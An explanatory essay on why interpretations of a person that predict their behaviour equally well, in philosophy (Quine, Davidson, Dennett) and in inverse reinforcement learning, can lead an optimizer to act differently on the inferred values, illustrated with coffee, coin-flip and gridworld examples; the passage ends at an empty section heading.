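# Why interpretations that predict a person equally well can diverge once their inferred values are optimized

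## When do two interpretations of a person predict the same behaviour?

An interpretation of a person assigns them beliefs, desires and a degree of rationality that together account for what they do. If Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard where she will be this evening, we expect Jay to be somewhere else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses this example to show how we combine beliefs and desires in everyday explanation and prediction. Philosophers of mind and language have long studied interpretation. Since about 2000, machine learning researchers have studied it too, in a field called inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what a person values from records of their behaviour.

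We can't observe beliefs or desires directly, so two interpretations of a person can predict the same behaviour when a difference in belief makes up for a difference in desire. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, describe someone who travels to a cafe that has already closed. The traveller may have wanted a drink and not known the closing time, or may have known it and gone because they like walking.

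Different assumptions about a person's rationality can also let different values explain the same behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One inference program modelled Alice as planning rationally apart from random slips. After six days in which Alice relaxed, it assigned a very high probability to her caring little about the task. Another program, given the same six days, allowed for the possibility that Alice was a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives too much weight to whatever is immediate. It never assigned a high probability to her caring little.

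Several interpretations can fit the same person's behaviour. Philosophers such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett held that choosing between them does no harm. That view is plausible when interpretations are used only for prediction and conversation, but less so when someone acts on the values an interpretation attributes to the person.

### Coffee every morning

Suppose a person drinks coffee every morning. One interpretation is that the person likes coffee and wants it. Another is that the person would rather not need coffee but can't wake up without it. Both predict a cup tomorrow and another the day after. But a friend who wanted to help would buy better beans under the first interpretation and help the person quit under the second. This example comes from a reader's comment on Stuart Armstrong's blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*.

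Both readings are plausible. Habitual consumers report that caffeine improves their alertness and mood, and regular use leads to dependence, according to *The Effect of Caffeine Consumption and Acute Withdrawal* (2026). *The Caffeinated Brain Part 1* (2026), a review of 63 studies, reports that the improvement in habitual users may only be relief from withdrawal, but found only six studies that examined this directly. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew a similar contrast between two addicts who both take the drug, one unwillingly and one who, as a Pomona College course page puts it, "is delighted by his condition".

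Suppose that on both readings an alert morning is worth 3 to the person and a groggy one is worth 0, and that the person is currently alert only after coffee. The enjoyment reading adds 1 for the coffee itself, while the dependence reading subtracts 1. Suppose also that a helper could gradually wean the person off coffee, after which they would wake up alert in a house with no coffee. This example leaves out the discomfort of withdrawal.

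| | Coffee, alert | No coffee, groggy | No coffee, alert after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment reading | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Dependence reading | 2 | 0 | 3 |

When the person can only drink coffee or go without, coffee scores higher under both readings. Once withdrawal is also possible, coffee still scores higher under the enjoyment reading, by 4 to 3, but withdrawal scores higher under the dependence reading, by 3 to 2.

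### Why not simply copy the person?

An assistant that copied the coffee drinker would end up drinking coffee. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that a robot that learns from someone's mornings that the person wants coffee should help the person get it, rather than want coffee itself. To do that, the robot has to separate what the person values from what the person happens to do.

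There are other reasons to infer a person's values rather than copy their behaviour. Imitation can at best match human performance, as Rohin Shah argues in *What is ambitious value learning?*, whereas a system that knew what people care about could pursue it more capably than they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) says that a description of someone's values carries over to new environments and is usually far shorter than a description of everything the person would do. Copying also fails when the actions available to the copier differ from those available to the person. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a self-driving car that tries to learn from 1930s drivers.

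The usual plan is to infer a person's values and hand them to an optimizer, an agent, human or artificial, that searches for the actions that score highest on those values. Shah concedes in the discussion below the essay that to do better than people do for themselves, the optimizer needs a good model of the mistakes people make. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is not enough to infer one.

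### The vocabulary

Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, slightly simplified, is enough for what follows.

- An *environment* is the set of situations a person can be in, the actions open there, and the chances of what each action leads to. In symbols it is (S, A, T, ŝ): states, actions, transition probabilities and a starting state.
- A *policy* is a rule saying what an agent does in each situation, π : S → A.
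- A *reward function* is a numerical score for outcomes or actions that represents what a person values, R : S × A → numbers.
- A *planner* is the process, rational or not, that turns the person's reward function into a policy, p(R) = π.
- *Regret* is the value lost, by a given reward function, compared with the best available policy. If V(π, R) is the total reward that policy π can expect by the lights of R, and π* is the policy that makes this as large as possible, then Reg(π, R) = V(π*, R) − V(π, R).

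An interpretation is then a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function. R contains the person's desires, while p contains their beliefs and degree of rationality, so p represents both the traveller's ignorance of the closing time and Alice's procrastination. In the coffee example, a helper incurs a regret of 1 every morning by buying beans for someone whose values fit the dependence reading, or by arranging withdrawal for someone whose values fit the enjoyment reading.

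### Three grades of agreement about behaviour

Two interpretations are *data-equivalent* when they fit everything observed so far equally well, but they can still predict different behaviour later. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The interpretation that this person enjoys boring tasks is data-equivalent to the true one until the last day, and it predicts 99% of the actions over all 100 days. If an interpretation identifies the goal correctly but makes even minor errors about how the tasks lead to it, its accuracy may fall below 99%, and selecting for predictive accuracy will then favour the wrong interpretation.

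Two interpretations are *equivalent in one environment* when they predict the same behaviour throughout that environment, though perhaps not in others. More observation of the same kind does not separate them. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour in a single environment is compatible with a whole family of rewards, "regardless of how rich the data is". One such reward is the logarithm of the probability that the person performs each action. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that this reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly for the noisy but goal-directed planner the paper assumes. It would assign a high reward to drinking coffee because the person drinks it, and would leave out alertness even if that is why they drink it.

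The enjoyment and dependence readings predict the same behaviour when the person can only drink coffee or skip it. Their predictions differ once someone offers the withdrawal programme, which a rational person would turn down if they had the enjoyment reading's values and accept if they had the dependence reading's.

Two interpretations are *fully predictively equivalent* when they predict the same behaviour by the person in every situation, including situations that will never arise. Such interpretations can still differ in more than wording. Suppose the person turns the withdrawal programme down. That refutes the dependence reading as it stands, but we can repair it by keeping its values, including the −1 for each cup, and adding a flaw in the planner. At the moment of choice, a craving makes each cup seem 2 points better than it is, while adding nothing to what the person gets out of it.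 Since −1 + 2 = +1, the person in this craving reading ranks every set of options exactly as the rational coffee lover in the enjoyment reading does. Observing the person in a new kitchen or making them a new offer therefore can't distinguish the two readings. Asking them can't either, because an answer is also behaviour and the same craving can shape it.

This repair is suspiciously easy to make. The comment that supplied the coffee case also applies it to heroin. People who tried heroin would then want it, so an interpreter could claim that people already want it and are making a mistake by not trying it. Most people would immediately reject that interpretation. Since it predicts every action correctly, they would be rejecting it because of what they think people are like.

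### Agreement about what to do

Two interpretations are *decision-equivalent* when optimizing the values they assign leads to the same actions, even if the numbers differ. Armstrong and Mindermann note that adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change which behaviour is best.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives the general condition. Let f(R) be the data that a person with reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be what someone wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy for a helper. Learning from the data is safe for computing g if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. Two rewards that agree in their predictions have the same f, but whether they are also decision-equivalent, meaning that they have the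 same g, depends on the case.

Whether two interpretations that predict the same behaviour diverge when optimized depends partly on what the optimizer can do. A helper who can only make coffee or not make it would make the same choice under both coffee readings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give each party its own list of actions. In one of their examples, a person can make two office supplies in total, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person's values are a single weight θ between 0 and 1, and the score is θ times the number of paperclips plus (1 − θ) times the number of staples. Someone with θ = 0.52 and someone with θ = 0.9, each acting rationally and alone, will both make two paperclips. The robot should make 90 paperclips for the person with θ = 0.9, because they score 81 and the mixed batch scores 50. For the person with θ = 0.52,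 it should make the mixed batch, which still scores 50, because 90 paperclips score only 46.8.

More evidence would help there. Give the person the robot's machinery and the difference in θ shows up in what the person makes. With full predictive equivalence that remedy is gone, and the recommendations can still differ. To predict the person, one runs the reward function through the person's own planner, so full predictive equivalence guarantees only that p₁(R₁) and p₂(R₂) are the same policy in every environment. An optimizer throws the person's planner away. It takes R₁ or R₂ and looks for the best policy by its own methods. On the craving reading it has the person's values without the person's craving, so it arranges the withdrawal; on the enjoyment reading it buys beans. The optimizer's actions are not part of the person's behaviour, and a complete record of that behaviour, actual and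 possible, does not say what they should be. (Some fully predictively equivalent interpretations are decision-equivalent all the same, for instance two that differ only in the scale of R.)

Armstrong's post contrasts this with physics. Imagine a theory on which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour either theory, and an engineer could use the angel theory just as well. With preferences, Armstrong argues, the choice between explanations that make identical predictions can have enormous consequences if someone programs an AI to maximize the inferred preferences. He concedes in a note that the contrast is imperfect, since an agent that cared about angels might act differently depending on which theory it believed. Theories with the same predictions can therefore recommend different actions when they differ on something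 that matters to whoever is acting, as interpretations of a person do.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

An interpreter might be unable to choose between two interpretations for two different reasons. *Underdetermination* means that the evidence so far does not settle which interpretation is right, though more evidence might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. There is a fact about what they bought, and looking in the bag would reveal it. *Indeterminacy* means that no possible evidence or further fact settles which interpretation is right.

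The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the distinction famous with an argument about translation. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit-part", and since one is never present without the other, the speaker's assent and dissent fit both. Noam Chomsky objected that this is ordinary underdetermination, which scientists face everywhere without concluding that there are no facts about tables and trees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains Quine's reply that Chomsky had missed the point, because adopting a total theory of nature settles the facts about tables and trees but still leaves rival translations open. Quine also held that the physical facts fix whatever facts there are, and that the physical facts relevant to meaning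 are facts about observable behaviour. Together, these claims imply that there is no fact about which translation is right.

Chomsky's objection still has force in the case of the coffee drinker. Interpretations that are data-equivalent, or equivalent in only one environment, are examples of underdetermination, since another day or another environment may separate them. If two interpretations are fully predictively equivalent, no behaviour can separate them. Whether this also amounts to indeterminacy depends on a premise like Quine's, that behaviour is the only evidence there is. Someone who thinks that enjoying coffee and craving it are different brain states, or feel different, will say that one of the two readings is true even though behaviour cannot reveal which.

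## Why have philosophers called the remaining indeterminacy harmless?

An interpreter choosing between two remaining interpretations of someone could end up believing something false about the person or treating them badly. Philosophers who call the choice harmless have mostly been concerned with false beliefs. According to Byrne's *Interpretivism*, Davidson and Dennett both start from the view that a suitably informed and idealized interpreter could discover everything there is to know about what a person believes and wants. If two interpretations both survive that interpreter's scrutiny, picking one can't be a mistake, because there is no further fact to get wrong.

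How reassuring this is depends on what an interpretation must do to survive, and Quine, Davidson and Dennett set different conditions.

### Quine's bushes

The rivals in Quine's argument are translation manuals, which pair the sentences of a foreign language with sentences of the translator's own. In a passage of *Word and Object* (1960) quoted by Piers Rawling, Quine calls translation "indeterminate in principle relative to the totality of speech dispositions". A speech disposition is a tendency to say something, or to assent or dissent when asked, in given circumstances. A speaker who would dissent from "gavagai" on seeing an owl has that disposition even if no owl ever turns up. Quine's rival manuals therefore fit everything the speaker has said and would say, which makes them fully equivalent as predictors of speech.

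Quine pictured people who grow up with the same language as "different bushes trimmed and trained to take the shape of identical elephants". The twigs inside differ, but the outline is the same. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, quotes this image and extends it to rival interpretations of a single person, which attribute different inner details to the person but fit the same outward behavior.

Quine thought that dispositions to behave settle whatever facts about meaning there are, so there is no further fact about meaning to find inside a person. Davidson writes in *Could There Be a Science of Rationality?* that Quine also denied that talk of beliefs and desires could form a science, but later accepted that it is useful in everyday life.

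Suppose a speaker of this language asks a host for two gavagai. One manual translates this as a request for rabbits, and the other as a request for undetached rabbit-parts. The second manual can't translate the phrase as "two undetached rabbit-parts", because one rabbit has far more than two parts, yet the speaker dissents from "two gavagai" when only one rabbit is there. The second translator therefore has to retranslate the number words too, until the phrase means something like "parts of two different rabbits", and a host using either manual brings two rabbits.

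The hosts agree because the two manuals make the whole sentence true in the same circumstances and differ only about what its words refer to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this argument about reference from another of Quine's arguments, about the meaning of whole sentences. If manuals can also disagree about whole sentences, two hosts might take one request as a request for different things, and nothing in the speaker's dispositions would settle which to bring.

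### Davidson's scales

Davidson agreed that more than one interpretation would fit a speaker, but denied that this made beliefs or meanings any less real. *What Is Present to the Mind?* (1989) compares attributing beliefs to weighing things. The Koh-i-noor diamond weighs 109 carats, about as much as 490 grains of wheat. Neither number is part of the diamond. We use numbers because the relations among them can represent relations among the things we weigh. If one thing weighs twice as many grams as another, it also weighs twice as many pounds.

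On Davidson's view, an interpreter uses sentences to keep track of a person's states of mind and how they relate to each other, much as we use numbers to keep track of temperatures. Two interpreters may use different sentences for the same state of mind, just as two forecasters may report the same temperature as 32 degrees Fahrenheit or 0 degrees Celsius. *A Defense of Derangement* (Pietroski, 1994) spells out the inference that Davidson rejects. Several temperature scales work equally well and none is the correct one, but that doesn't mean there is no fact about how warm the air is.

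Pietroski also quotes Davidson applying the idea to values. Davidson wrote that if the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how much someone values three alternatives, then −17, −2 and +13 do too, and that "indeterminacy of this kind cannot be of genuine concern."

Davidson's two scales are more alike than they look. The rule 15x − 32 converts the first to the second, so each step of 1 on the first is a step of 15 on the second. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit also means multiplying by one constant and adding another. The table compares Davidson's two scales with a third set of numbers that preserves only the order of the alternatives.

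| | Worst | Middle | Best | Coin flip between worst and best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's first scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Davidson's second scale | −17 | −2 | 13 | −2 |
| Same order only | 1 | 2 | 10 | 5.5 |

The coin flip is exactly as good as the middle alternative on both of Davidson's scales, but much better on the third set of numbers, so a person with those values would choose differently when offered the gamble.

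The rule 15x − 32 never changes how gambles rank by expected value. If a gamble yields outcomes worth xᵢ with probabilities qᵢ, its expected value on the new scale is Σqᵢ(15xᵢ − 32). Since the probabilities add up to 1, this equals 15Σqᵢxᵢ − 32, which is higher whenever the original expected value, Σqᵢxᵢ, is higher.

The change is therefore also harmless to an optimizer. It multiplies every policy's regret by 15, so a policy with no regret still has none.

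An optimizer could still go wrong by using the numbers in ways such a scale doesn't support. If it adds up daily scores and counts stopping as 0 on both scales, it will continue with the middle alternative on the first scale, where each day adds 2, but stop at once on the second, where each day subtracts 2. If it adds one person's scores to another's, moving the first person to the second scale gives that person's wishes 15 times as much weight. Davidson's example is correct for the case it concerns, which is one person choosing among complete alternatives.

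The readings of the coffee drinker are a harder test. When the only options are coffee and no coffee, their scores are 4 and 0 on the enjoyment reading and 2 and 0 on the dependence reading. Halving the first pair gives the second, so the readings differ only in scale, as do any two readings that rank two options in the same order. Adding withdrawal as a third option makes the scores 4, 0 and 3 on the enjoyment reading and 2, 0 and 3 on the dependence reading. A change of scale that keeps 0 at 0 and 3 at 3 leaves every other number unchanged too, so it can't turn 4 into 2.

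Two interpretations that make all the same predictions can still differ in more than scale. For example, the craving reading makes the same predictions as the enjoyment reading but assigns the same values as the dependence reading.

Davidson had a mathematical reason to expect only differences of scale. *Could There Be a Science of Rationality?* describes a theory that measures belief as probability and desire on a scale like Fahrenheit. The theory rests partly on two theorems about a person whose preferences meet certain conditions. The first is that numbers can represent the person's beliefs and desires. The second is that the preferences fix the probabilities, once certainty is set to 1, and fix the numbers for desires except for changes of scale, such as replacing each value x with 15x − 32.

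Both theorems assume that the person is perfectly rational. In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, they fix a rational planner p and leave only the reward function R to be inferred. The craving reading changes p, so the theorems do not rule it out. Davidson admits that the formal theory has no room for irrationality, and that fitting it to real people takes "large doses" of charity. Charity does count against the craving reading, because on that reading the person makes a mistake with every cup. Davidson's confidence that only a choice of scale remains therefore depends on charity as well as on agreement in prediction.

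The 1, 2, 3 example also leaves beliefs out. The two explanations of the traveller at the closed cafe differ in belief as well as desire, and no change of scale turns a desire for a drink into a desire for a walk. In Frank Ramsey's decision theory, the second theorem shows that trades between belief and desire are never mere changes of scale for a rational person, since the preferences fix the probabilities. But Davidson's theory draws on Richard Jeffrey's version, and according to a footnote, the remarks about scales apply strictly only to Ramsey's. In Jeffrey's theory, the numbers for belief and desire can shift together while every preference stays the same, which may matter when an optimizer keeps the person's desires but uses its own beliefs.

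### What do the scales measure?

Rawling argued in 2006 that the measurement analogy is not enough to support Davidson's view that the indeterminacy is harmless. When we switch from feet to inches, the objects and their order by length stay the same, and multiplying by twelve converts the old numbers into the new ones. Rawling asked what stays the same when we switch from one interpretation to another.

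The person's beliefs and desires can't be what the interpretations have in common, because the interpretations disagree about them. The beliefs and desires need not even match one for one. Rawling imagines a movement that one interpretation treats as a signal and another treats as a scratch, where both account for all the relevant behaviour. Explaining a signal takes more beliefs and desires than explaining a scratch, and some of them have no counterpart in the second interpretation.

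Rawling concludes that adequate interpretations must respect charity but need to agree only on behavioural dispositions, which are tendencies to make certain bodily movements in certain circumstances, described without mentioning beliefs or desires. There is no general rule for converting one interpretation into another.

This creates a problem for Davidson. If there is no more to beliefs than an interpreter can discover, and interpreters can discover only dispositions that fit many different sets of beliefs, then beliefs start to look like useful fictions. Yet under the principle of charity, the interpreter must treat the person as having beliefs, most of them true. Rawling suggests that Davidson could avoid this problem by showing that interpretation is far less indeterminate than Davidson claims in some of his essays.

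Pietroski's defence of Davidson suggests another reply, that two theories of what a speaker means can both correctly describe the same linguistic competence. This answers the charge that the speaker has no competence to describe. But it doesn't explain what that competence is, if it is more than the dispositions Rawling identifies, or how it could determine what the person wants.

An optimizer needs the conversion rule that Rawling finds missing. In the 1, 2, 3 example, the rule guaranteed that whatever scored highest on one scale also scored highest on the other. Shared dispositions don't guarantee this. A helper who thought the movement was a signal would answer it, while one who thought it was a scratch might offer something for the itch.

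Davidson acknowledged another difference between minds and temperatures. People can agree on how numbers work and use them to record what everyone can observe, but an interpreter has to measure other minds with their own sentences and standards of rationality. Checking those standards against other people's would mean interpreting those people, which requires using the same standards again.

Lewis (1974) took a contrary view in *Radical Interpretation*, holding that a proof that two interpretations could satisfy every known constraint perfectly would show only "that we have not yet found all the constraints". He allowed for indeterminacy where no interpretation fits perfectly and several strike different compromises, as might happen with a compulsive thief whose desires are confused.

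### How much room does a complex person leave?

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gave a more practical reason not to worry, which was that radically different interpretations of equal merit were important in theory but "practically negligible" for human beings.

The argument begins with a thermostat, which we could describe as believing the room is too cold and wanting the boiler on. But the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. We naturally say its beliefs are about this boiler only because it is attached to this boiler.

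Now suppose engineers give the device more ways to sense and act. They add an eye that can spot shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is probably cold in December. It also learns to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to find another job that the same inner workings could do. Eventually only one interpretation remains in practice, though others remain possible in principle. People have much richer connections to their surroundings than this device does, so Dennett expected very little room for rival interpretations of them.

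This is a good argument about the subject of a person's thoughts, but it does less to separate the two readings of the coffee drinker. On both readings, the person is thinking about coffee and mornings. The readings differ on whether the coffee itself is good or bad for the person, by the person's own values. Giving the person more senses and skills would produce more behaviour to predict, but the craving reading can always match the enjoyment reading's predictions.

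Dennett's interpreter starts by assuming that the person is perfectly rational and has the desires they ought to have, such as desires for survival, comfort and freedom from pain. The interpreter then corrects these assumptions where the person's behaviour demands it. Much like Davidson's principle of charity, this starting point would favour a reading that doesn't attribute a constant mistake to the person.

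Dennett also allowed for exceptions. When people seem to deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, he thought that even in mild cases there may be no fact about exactly what they believe and want. Such cases would be common for an optimizer meant to help people with their weaknesses. Alice's putting off a tedious task until the last day may be one.

### Brown, Jones and Ella

Ten years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett called Davidson's comparison with temperature "a flawed analogy" and instead proposed a comparison with printed patterns that contain some random noise.

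A rectangle of ten rows of ninety dots, in which each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, looks like five black bars. If random errors change some of the dots, we can still describe the rectangle as five bars and list the exceptions, which takes less space than listing all 900 dots as long as there aren't too many exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if such a shorter description exists. For many purposes we can leave out the list of exceptions and just say how much noise there is.

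Dennett describes two interpreters, Brown and Jones, who agree about the general shape of the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella but idealize her differently. One may treat as noise what the other counts as part of the pattern, so they sometimes make different predictions. In Dennett's most dramatic case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones disagrees.

The two interpreters can still have equally good records. To add some numbers to Dennett's case, suppose each makes 100 predictions. They are both right 80 times and both wrong 8 times. They disagree the other 12 times, and each is right in 6 of those, so each is right 86 times in total. If the wins in those 12 cases follow no pattern that would help either interpreter improve, the tie could last indefinitely, and Dennett sees no reason to say that one interpretation is closer to the truth.

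Ella's suicide would not necessarily settle whether Jones's or Brown's interpretation is better. Jones could attribute the failed prediction to noise, and Dennett thinks this would be no more arbitrary than Brown doing the same after wrongly predicting whether Ella would order steak or lobster.

Dennett accepts the objection that a closer look at Ella would have favoured Brown, at least in the last few seconds or fractions of a second before the fatal moment. But to find such evidence earlier, the interpreters would have had to study the workings of her body and brain, and both interpreters had chosen to ignore those details so that they could predict her more simply. Dennett also denies that an interpreter can explain away everything. An interpreter who has to claim that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and then invent a reason for that mistake, has probably got her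 wrong.

Dennett concludes that two different patterns in a person's behaviour can be equally real, with no deeper fact to decide between them, and that the observer may choose between them on practical grounds. He adds that Davidson, if he accepted this, would have to grant that indeterminacy is not trivial after all. So in 1991 Dennett no longer offered the reassurance of *True Believers*, at least for cases like Ella's.

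There may be strong practical grounds for preferring one interpretation. A record of 86 out of 100 counts a prediction about dinner the same as a prediction about suicide. A friend deciding whether to stay with Ella tonight needs to know whether Brown or Jones is right about one of their 12 disagreements, and their overall records are little help. Even a record restricted to life-and-death predictions might include too few to show which of them is more reliable.

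The phrase "they agree in prediction" therefore suits Quine and Davidson better than Dennett. Quine's manuals fit everything the speaker would say, and Davidson's interpretations must capture everything significant about the person's thought and speech. Dennett's Brown and Jones make different predictions but are right equally often. They aren't strictly data-equivalent either, since each fails to fit some behaviour that the other gets right.

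A footnote in *Real Patterns* describes a case closer to the two readings of the coffee drinker. Two people agree exactly about what an artifact will do, but they take it for different Turing machines, idealized computers that follow fixed rules. Both think it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which of its actions are errors. Dennett held that the question of which machine it really is has no answer. Anyone repairing the artifact would still have to decide which actions to correct.

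## Do interpretations that match in one environment still agree when the environment changes?

The people in Dennett's footnote disagreed about which of an artifact's actions were errors. But even if an interpreter knows how a person chooses, including how often they make errors, and is unsure only about the reward function, two interpretations can predict the same behavior in one environment and lead an optimizer to do opposite things in another.

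Suppose a person can choose between a fair coin flip and a sure payoff worth 0.8, and usually takes the flip. On the *heads reading*, the person values heads at 2 and tails at 0. On the *tails reading*, those values are swapped. Under both readings, the flip is worth 1 on average, which is 0.2 more than the sure payoff.

The two readings also predict the same mistakes. In a common model of a noisily rational person, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βV), where V is the option's value and β measures how sensitive the person is to differences in value. If β is 5, both readings predict that the person will take the flip 73% of the time. Observing more of the person's choices about fair flips will never provide evidence for one reading over the other.

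Now suppose an optimizer can decide how the coin lands. It picks heads under the heads reading and tails under the tails reading, and expects a payoff of 2. If it has the wrong reading, the person gets 0, so the regret is 2. The person would have been better off with the sure 0.8 or an ordinary coin toss.

Such a person needn't be odd. Someone who attends every game between two evenly matched teams may support either one. Their attendance doesn't reveal which, and their preference matters only to someone who can control who wins.

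### Differences that don't matter in one environment

To describe the coin, we need a reward function R(s, a, s′) that can depend on the next state s′ as well as the current state s and action a. We also need a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. Three kinds of change to a reward function do not affect how it ranks policies.

- *Positive rescaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number, as when Davidson moved from one scale to another.
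- *Potential shaping* moves reward between earlier and later steps. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).
- *Redistribution over next states* changes the rewards for the possible results of an action while keeping their average the same.

Potential shaping works because it adds a state's potential, multiplied by the discount factor γ, when the person arrives there and subtracts the full potential when they leave. The person leaves one step later, so discounting multiplies the subtraction by γ too, and the two cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it is the same whatever the person does. In a problem that never ends, adding a constant to every reward is the special case where all states have the same potential.

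Skalse and colleagues introduced redistribution over next states in their 2023 paper. With a fair coin, it turns the heads reading into the tails reading, because the average of 2 and 0 is the same in either order. It also allows any change to the reward for a result that can't happen.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies in an environment the same way exactly when some combination of potential shaping, redistribution and positive rescaling converts one into the other. They also showed that two reward functions produce the same behaviour in a noisily rational person, with known β and γ, exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and redistribution. Rescaling affects behaviour because such a person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

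Any reward function that fits such a person's behaviour therefore ranks policies exactly as the true one does, so both have the same best policies. The same is true in a related model where the person values some randomness in their own actions. So the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the optimizer acts in the environment where the person was observed and uses the same discount factor. Then the choice between interpretations is like Davidson's choice between scales, although the interpretations can differ in more than scale.

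A person's mistakes help an observer infer their values, because a perfectly rational person would always take the best action and never reveal how much better it is than the others or which one comes second. Skalse and Abate showed that reward functions that fit a perfect chooser share the same best policies but can rank the other policies differently, except in an environment with one state and two actions.

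### How small a change is enough?

When the optimizer can rig the coin, it acts in a different environment from the one where the interpreter watched the person. The coin used to land heads half the time, but now it lands on whichever side the optimizer picks.

That is a big change, but Skalse and Abate proved that even a small change in the environment is not guaranteed to do little harm. They measured the distance between two reward functions in a given environment by removing any differences due to the three harmless changes, then comparing what was left. The distance runs from 0, when the two rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. If the distance is small, optimizing one reward function is guaranteed to cause little regret as measured by the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

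Suppose the probabilities of an action's outcomes differ even slightly between the old and new environments, in even a single state. Then for any behaviour the person might have shown, there are two reward functions that both fit it perfectly but are as far apart as possible in the new environment, with a distance of 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The same is true if the discount factor changes by any amount, unless actions make no difference to what happens next.

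A tiny change in the coin's odds can matter a lot when its two sides differ greatly in value. Suppose one side is worth 1 + K and the other 1 − K, where K was 1 in the original example. A fair flip is worth 1 whatever K is, but if the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the flip is worth 1 + 0.02K on the heads reading and 1 − 0.02K on the tails reading. With K = 1, these values are 1.02 and 0.98, so an optimizer should choose the flip over the sure 0.8 on both readings. With K = 100, they are 3 and −1, so it should choose the flip on the heads reading and the sure 0.8 on the tails reading.

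| Chance of heads | Flip on the heads reading | Flip on the tails reading | Readings disagree about flip or 0.8 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | never |
| 51% | 1 + 0.02K | 1 − 0.02K | K is above 10 |
| 60% | 1 + 0.2K | 1 − 0.2K | K is above 1 |
| 100% | 1 + K | 1 − K | K is above 0.2 |

If the chance of heads is ½ + ε, the interpretations disagree once K exceeds 0.1/ε. This can happen however small ε is, because the person's choices about a fair coin don't limit how large K can be.

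Changing the discount factor can also make matching interpretations disagree, because rewards that used to cancel over time may no longer do so. Skalse and Abate describe a person who can go straight to a destination or make a stop on the way. Suppose that going straight is worth 0. On one interpretation, the stop brings an immediate reward of 1 and nothing later. On another, it brings an immediate reward of 91, then −100 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the stop is worth 1 on both interpretations, because 91 − 0.9 × 100 = 1. A slightly more patient optimizer, with a factor of 0.95, still values the stop at 1 on the first interpretation, but at 91 − 95 = −4 on the second.

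This assumes that the interpreter knows the person's discount factor. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) notes that John Rust had shown by 1994 that choices don't reveal the discount factor without further assumptions.

### How much does it help to limit the stakes?

The theorems about small changes depend on reward functions with huge stakes that happen to cancel in the old environment. Someone who won or lost 100 on every toss would probably look nervous, but the model includes only their choices. If we know from another source that K is at most 10, the two readings no longer disagree about whether to flip a 51% coin.

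Even when K is larger, a limit on K limits the loss. The two interpretations assign the flip values that differ by 4εK, so acting on the wrong one loses at most 4εK in a single choice. For a 51% coin, that is 0.04K, or at most 0.8 if K is at most 20.

A limit on K offers much less protection against an optimizer that can fix the coin's outcome. In that case ε is ½ and the possible loss is 2K, which for K = 1 is the regret of 2 in the original example. Small changes to an environment are dangerous only if the hidden stakes are enormous, but a powerful optimizer can make changes large enough to be dangerous even when the stakes are ordinary.

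In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, two reward functions agree in one environment but lead to opposite choices in another. Someone walks on a slippery grid. When they try to step right, they are equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up and to the right, or diagonally down and to the right. The other directions work the same way. The first reward function gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any move that ends further left. The second gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal on that side, with the signs reversed on the left. Under both, trying to step right is worth 1 on average, trying to step left is worth −1, and trying to step up or down is worth 0. If the grid stops being slippery, every step goes straight. Going right is then still best under the first reward function, but going left is best under the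 second.

We could limit what rewards depend on instead of limiting their size. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, redistribution by itself has nothing to change, and Skalse and Abate's theorem about changed probabilities no longer applies. But they point out that potential shaping and redistribution together can still convert one such reward function into another. In the coin example, suppose we pay the person just after the coin lands, for whatever they do next in the state "heads" or "tails". The payoff now depends only on the current state and action, but we still can't tell the two readings apart using a fair coin.

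The person's values also have to fall within any such limit. A learning program that considers only small or simple rewards will do badly with someone whose values are neither. If the person's values probably fall within the limit, any guarantee it provides holds with that same probability. Skalse and Abate analyze the worst case, so we can't infer from their results how often a typical person's values would cause trouble.

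### What can economists predict without knowing payoffs?

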